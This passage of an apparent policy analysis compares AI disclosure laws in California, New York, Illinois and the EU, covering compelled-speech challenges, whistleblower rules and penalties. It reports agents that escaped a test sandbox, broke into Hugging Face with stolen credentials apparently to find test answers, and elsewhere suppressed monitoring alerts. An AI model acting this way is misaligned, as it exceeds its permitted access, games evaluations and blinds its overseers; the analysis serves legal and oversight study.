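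The 2026 paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests, as a compromise, that companies could publish redacted versions of the reports on internal use that they already file in California and New York. This would take little extra work because the reports have to exist anyway. The paper concedes that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check them, but argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because their written statements could later be used against them.

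This argument is too optimistic about a company that expects nobody to check its claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company describes a dangerous internal model as low-risk, that statement will count against the company only if one of these sources reveals the truth.

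Keeping information from the public is easier to defend when a capable regulator can see it. The EU's AI Office can read the full Model Report and test the model itself. California's Office of Emergency Services gets only a summary, so the public there has a stronger claim to the details.

### The compelled-speech objection

American companies could also argue that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give this argument some support.

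In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the company that runs the social network X challenged a California law requiring large platforms to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects rather than just state facts about a product. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

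A month before that decision, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court had blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The businesses would have given these reports to the state on request, and the state would have kept them confidential, so confidential filing doesn't necessarily avoid the objection.

A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same flaw. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to escape human control, and the developer must explain in its framework which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it would respond. On this view, the state is making the developer take a public position in a scientific and political debate.

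California's best reply is that most of a transparency report is factual. American courts apply a more lenient test when a law requires a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. A model's 60% score on a set of hacking tasks is a fact about a product, like a car's crash-test result, but a company's judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable" is closer to an opinion.

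The state can also point out that SB 53 is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas in *NetChoice* the court worried that the state was using the reports to make businesses censor lawful content. Preventing mass deaths is a very strong reason for a disclosure law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad policies and acting too late may leave people unprotected. Disclosure gives legislators evidence before they decide on stricter rules. A developer might reply that legislators could get the same evidence from confidential reports, so forcing it to publish goes further than necessary.

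xAI has raised similar issues in its lawsuit against AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

The trade-secret argument against AB 2013 would be weaker against SB 53, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and AB 2013 does not. In the same week that xAI sued over AB 2013, it published a framework that it said complied with SB 53.

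If a developer challenged SB 53, the requirement to publish transparency reports would probably be easier to defend than the requirement to publish frameworks. But the frameworks matter more for enforcement, because a developer has to follow what it has written. If a court struck down the duty to write and publish a framework, California would have little left to enforce when a developer tested its models badly.

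## Detecting and punishing breaches

A regulator can sometimes find a skipped test by reading the company's published documents. Suppose Company A, the invented developer that promised 50 attempts per hacking task but made only 20, gives the true number in its transparency report. Anyone who compares the report with the company's framework will notice the breach. If the company leaves the number out, which the state laws allow, the regulator would need the test logs or a tip from an employee to find the breach.

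Company B's documents contain no such contradiction, because the company promised so little in its framework. A false score is also hard to spot without checking the logs or repeating the test.

### Who has which evidence

| Source of evidence | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filings | Technical file on request, and a full Model Report from signatories of the Code | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks | As in California | As in California, plus redacted audit reports once audits start |
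| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential reporting tool and general EU whistleblower law | Special protection for some safety staff | No rules in the RAISE Act | Special protection for some safety staff |
| Outside tests of the model | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
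| Regulator's own tests | Yes | No right of access | No right of access | No right of access |

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these regulators that can test a model without the developer's consent. It has sent requests for information but isn't publicly known to have run any tests.

The victim of an incident may notice it before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

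The states' laws are also vulnerable in court because they rely on published documents. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has taken its case against California's training-data law to a federal appeals court. The lower court applied an intermediate First Amendment test, but the company wants "strict scrutiny", which is much harder for a law to survive. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for the company could threaten the disclosure duties in all three states' frontier laws.

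### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in AGORA, a developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that their information shows such a breach or danger.

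These rules work better for Company A than for Company B. A tester at Company A who reports the missing attempts is reporting a breach of the Act, even if the model is harmless. A tester at Company B who thinks the benchmark is useless has no breach to report. That tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult to have when nobody has run a good test.

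Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on each report. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

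The definition leaves out contractors and many engineers. An engineer who maintains the company's network and sees AI agents leaving a test environment might not meet it. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected violations, but it doesn't give them access to the anonymous channel.

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower rules, so employees there have to rely on general employment law. This gap matters more for a developer whose testers all work in New York than for one whose safety team works in San Francisco and is protected by SB 53.

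### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They had apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

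Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

A developer has to report this to California only if it meets one of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident:

| Definition | The break-in | Met? |
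|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury | The agents took credentials and data, with no known injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack is on the Act's list, but the known damage was far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, with no known injuries | No |
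| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents escaped OpenAI's controls during a hacking test | Arguable |

The fourth definition requires deception of the developer. Exploiting a software flaw can get around a control without deceiving anyone, and the stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This allegation is general, so the agents' logs would be needed to establish whether they deceived OpenAI during this break-in.

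KQED reads the Act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software inside a closed environment. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get out of that environment, they did something the test wasn't designed to elicit.

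They would also need to have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could argue that agents able to break into a technology company's servers could do the same to a power grid. OpenAI could reply that copying five datasets is far less serious than killing 50 people.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI could have filed a report anyway, but the office keeps these reports confidential. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

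A later discovery fits the fourth definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in ordinary use rather than being tested, and an agent that suppresses an alert is hiding something from its developer. The state would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk that the definition requires.

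### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and classified it as its first model with "high" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

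Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but had no definitive way to measure it.

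Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a fair challenge to OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't settle how to read the framework.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding had appeared by early December. In any case it brought, the office would also have to establish which document was binding, because OpenAI now has a separate statutory framework. If OpenAI already had one in February, the attorney general might have to argue that the company misled the public about its safeguards, rather than that it violated that framework.

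The Midas Project could compare a published policy with a published system card, so it needed no inside information. The same method had worked before SB 53 applied. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI's own documents showed the company had violated a new safety policy when it released a coding model in August 2025.

Watchdogs can also face legal pressure. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has described such subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Whatever the reason, a small non-profit may hesitate to accuse a company that can make it pay for lawyers.

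### California's lawsuit over the break-in

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit relies on laws older than SB 53 and claims that OpenAI used unfair or misleading business practices and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance. As of early December, there was no known public action seeking penalties under SB 53 itself.

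This choice makes sense because Bonta doesn't have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident, and he can ask for a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't allow. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The civil penalties he seeks are small, at up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be:

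80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court that counted every misleading statement to every user could reach a far higher figure.

The complaint contrasts those 80 cases with the 27 that OpenAI had reported publicly. The 80 were losses of control, not 80 successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the state's claim that OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI denies stonewalling. It said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

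The lawsuit could produce evidence that would not come out under SB 53. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, could give "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" (quoted in Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The public might never see that accounting if the two sides settle.

Other cases could help. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack in September, and 15 other states have told the company to preserve its records. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

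### What a breach would cost

Take a developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion, and treat euros and dollars as equal to keep the comparison simple.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Violations needed to reach 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 600 million | 3% | 1 |
| California | 1 million per violation | 0.005% | 600 |
| New York and Illinois | 1 million, then 3 million for each later violation | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 201 |
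| South Korea | About 20,300 | 0.0001% | About 29,600 |

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose Company A has this turnover and saves $10 million by making fewer attempts, hiring only one evaluator and releasing its model early. If California counts one violation, the company comes out $9 million ahead even if the attorney general is certain to catch it. At the EU's maximum, the expected fine exceeds the saving once the chance of a fine passes 1.7%:

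10 million ÷ 600 million ≈ 1.7%

The Commission might well impose a much smaller fine for a first offence. If it imposed 60 million, the chance would have to be about 17%. The Commission would also have to show that the poor test infringed the AI Act, because a broken promise isn't an infringement in itself.

A company may fear the reaction of its investors and customers more than California's penalties. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1% of its value after a scandal, its owners would lose $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Customers such as banks and government agencies might also switch to a competitor.

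These losses occur only if the public finds out, and they can fall on the wrong company. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack itself, and its spokesperson complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer that kept quiet would have avoided the bad publicity. This is a good argument for requiring all developers to report such incidents, although Bonta's figures suggest that OpenAI's disclosures were far from complete.

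### Proposals for stronger checks

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That risk is modest if the requirement applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if legislators extended the requirement to start-ups.

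Monitoring alone doesn't guarantee a quick response. California alleges that in September OpenAI detected an agent's escape from its test environment within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

In September, the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, also asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify compliance, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They presented the agreement, which companies could refuse to join, as a stopgap, saying AI was moving faster than governments.

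Two smaller changes to SB 53 would probably help more. Legislators could count any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's systems as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. They could also require developers to keep their test logs and let the state inspect a random sample. An inspector who picked ten of Company A's 200 hacking tasks would see that the model got 20 attempts at each instead of 50, without having to run the model or wait for an employee to come forward.
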